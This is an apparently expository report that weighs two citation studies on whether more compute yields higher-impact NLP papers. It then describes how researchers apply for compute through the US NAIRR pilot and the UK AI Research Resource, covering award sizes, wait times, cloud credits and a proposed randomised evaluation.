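If compute limits what researchers can achieve, papers from groups with more compute should be better on average. Two studies have tested this using citations. Hao and colleagues looked at foundation-model papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers all main-conference papers from three leading NLP conferences.

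| | Hao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5,889 accepted papers, 2022–2024 | 13,921 accepted papers, 2020–2025 |
| Share that state the number of GPUs | about 17% | 38.5% (with an identifiable model) |
| Measure of hardware | number of GPUs, and their combined speed | combined peak speed of the largest setup in the paper |
| Controls | none reported for the citation result | year, conference, topic, team size, number of organisations |
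| Result | modest correlation for GPU count, stronger for speed | 3.5 percentile points for ten times the speed |

Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more highly cited papers. They acknowledge that reputation and connections probably contribute, since a famous laboratory can attract both GPUs and readers. They also report that papers that used more GPUs were more likely to be accepted at the eight conferences, but their data included rejected papers from only one, where accepted and rejected papers used very similar amounts of hardware.

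Chen and colleagues studied 2,194 papers old enough to have collected citations, comparing those from the same year and on the same topic. Papers that used ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations on average, for example between the 53rd and 54th percentiles instead of at the 50th. Among papers with information on the authors' earlier citations and the standing of their institutions, adjusting for both lowered the estimate from 3.1 to 2.7 points. A different way of ranking papers gave an estimate of 1.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

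Hardware explained only another 0.4% of the variation in citation rank. It is therefore nearly useless for predicting which paper will do well, but its effect could still be important, because citations vary for so many other reasons. The expected number of citations rose by 61% for each tenfold increase in computing power, which looks much larger than 3.5 percentile points, but a few very highly cited papers strongly influence the 61% figure. Compute may help mainly with rare successes, as one would expect if the value of research is heavy-tailed, though the study can't establish this.

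Chen and colleagues' controls also remove part of the effect they want to measure. If a lack of GPUs leads a researcher to study grammar instead of training language models, they compare her only with other grammar researchers. Her change of topic might be the largest effect of the shortage, but the result leaves it out.

Such choices appear to be common. Only 13% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection were about pre-training, which used significantly more GPUs than other work, while 49% were about using finished models. Khandelwal and colleagues describe one possible drawback. Researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, an influential 2021 model that connects pictures and text, largely to its training objective. About three years after the model came out, controlled experiments showed that they had given the objective too much credit. More groups with enough compute to run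 such tests might have corrected the mistake sooner.

Both studies provide little evidence about the largest experiments. The median accepted paper in Hao and colleagues' data used four GPUs, and among the 2025 papers in Chen and colleagues' data that stated how many GPUs they used, only 12% used more than eight. Papers that call a company's model over the internet may also depend on enormous amounts of compute without listing any GPUs.

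The hardware reported in published papers is also an incomplete record of research compute. Hao and colleagues asked first authors how many GPUs they had used. Among the 140 papers for which they could compare the answers with the text, 46% of first authors had used more GPUs than they had reported, partly for experiments that they left out. These experiments are often failed trials, which are important to the argument for fast iteration.

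Citations are also a weak measure of progress. They measure attention, so a widely used dataset or model can collect thousands of citations even if it contains no new method. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret. The Muon optimizer came from a public speedrun rather than a conference paper, so this kind of study would have missed its origin.

### Applying for a public machine

Governments have tried to give researchers outside the big companies access to larger machines. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024. It matches researchers with machines and services that government agencies, universities and companies provide. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*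 (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The money is for coordination, a single portal and user support, rather than a large new machine.

Researchers can apply to the pilot in two main ways. A Start-Up request needs only a short project description and leads to a small, capped award within two weeks, according to the NAIRR Pilot (2025). These projects last up to three months, and UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) advises using them to prove that a program works at scale before asking for more. A full request needs a three-page proposal. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, full requests have no fixed upper limit, and if a proposal arrives by the 15th, reviewers typically decide by the end of the following month.

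Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is built around two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Zenith in Cambridge. The public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) describes the entry-level Gateway route in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Applicants describe their project and answer assessment questions in an online form, and a member of staff reviews the answers. UKRI also runs a faster route for small and medium-sized companies. It offers larger awards through its *AIRR Innovator route* and *AI open access call*, both of which had fixed deadlines in 2026.

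| Route | Award | Time to a decision or access |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Start-Up | small, capped amount for up to 3 months | decision within 2 weeks |
| NAIRR full request | no fixed upper limit | decision in about 6 to 11 weeks |
| AIRR Rapid Access (companies) | 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | access within 2 weeks |
| AIRR Gateway | up to 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | access in about a month |
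| AIRR Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over 6 months | start 4 to 8 weeks after the deadline |
| AIRR open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | start at least 5 weeks after the deadline |

The range for a full NAIRR request assumes that a proposal submitted on the 16th waits for the next round. A Gateway award is equivalent to four or five GPUs running day and night for three months. A typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could already use about that many GPUs for a few days. The award is enough for 625 of the two-hour, eight-chip tests in the two-laboratory example. The largest award in the open access call equals about 160 GPUs running for a year. That is enough for serious experiments with medium-sized models but less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5.

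The application delay comes once per award, so it slows research less than an equally long queue before every run would. It still matters for short projects. A Gateway user waits about a month for three months of access and may have to apply again if the results suggest a new line of work that needs more compute, although UKRI allows one top-up of 50%. Award holders may also have to queue for the machine itself.

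UKRI expects Innovator applicants to have used a smaller award first. If they haven't, it treats their first month as a trial. This resembles successive halving, applied to research teams instead of training runs. An earlier British call, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, was open only to experienced GPU users. They had to show that their progress was limited by the scale of their compute rather than by expertise, which many of CSET's respondents would have struggled to do.

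Rules like these favour people who already have experience with large machines. For a similar reason, CSET warned that providing large-scale compute could widen existing inequalities. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of national academic computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three quarters of the computing time.

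### Cloud credits or a place in the queue

Both countries also offer some cloud computing, which in principle lets researchers start a job whenever they want. Microsoft offered the NAIRR pilot $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, but some of its credits have had application deadlines. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* describes a call for up to $3.5 million in credits that was open from 1 August to 15 September 2025, for projects starting on 1 October, so even a team that applied on the first day would have waited two months. According to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant*, other NAIRR projects get a dedicated system on Nvidia's cloud, so they don't compete with other groups for it. In Britain, the government had added a cloud access call to the *AI Research Resource* (2025) by July 2026.

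CSET's survey respondents would probably have preferred money to either kind of compute. When Gelles and colleagues asked which government resources would be useful, 325 people chose grants and 268 chose compute. Researchers can spend a grant on cloud computing, their own machines or another programmer. Several respondents also doubted that a government could predict what they would need.

No published evaluation seems to compare on-demand credits with queued allocations of the same size. NAIRR's figures include the number of teams served, but not their discoveries or waiting times. Comparing the results of existing projects wouldn't show which form of access works better either, because teams that choose the cloud probably differ from those that choose a supercomputer.

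The Gateway route could provide part of the answer. UKRI sorts applications into three tiers and, when there isn't enough compute for everyone, chooses partly at random within the top two. Applicants who won and lost the same draw should be similar on average, so comparing their later work would show what the compute itself contributed. To measure the value of immediate access, UKRI would also have to randomly give some winners cloud credits and others the same number of GPU-hours on a shared machine.
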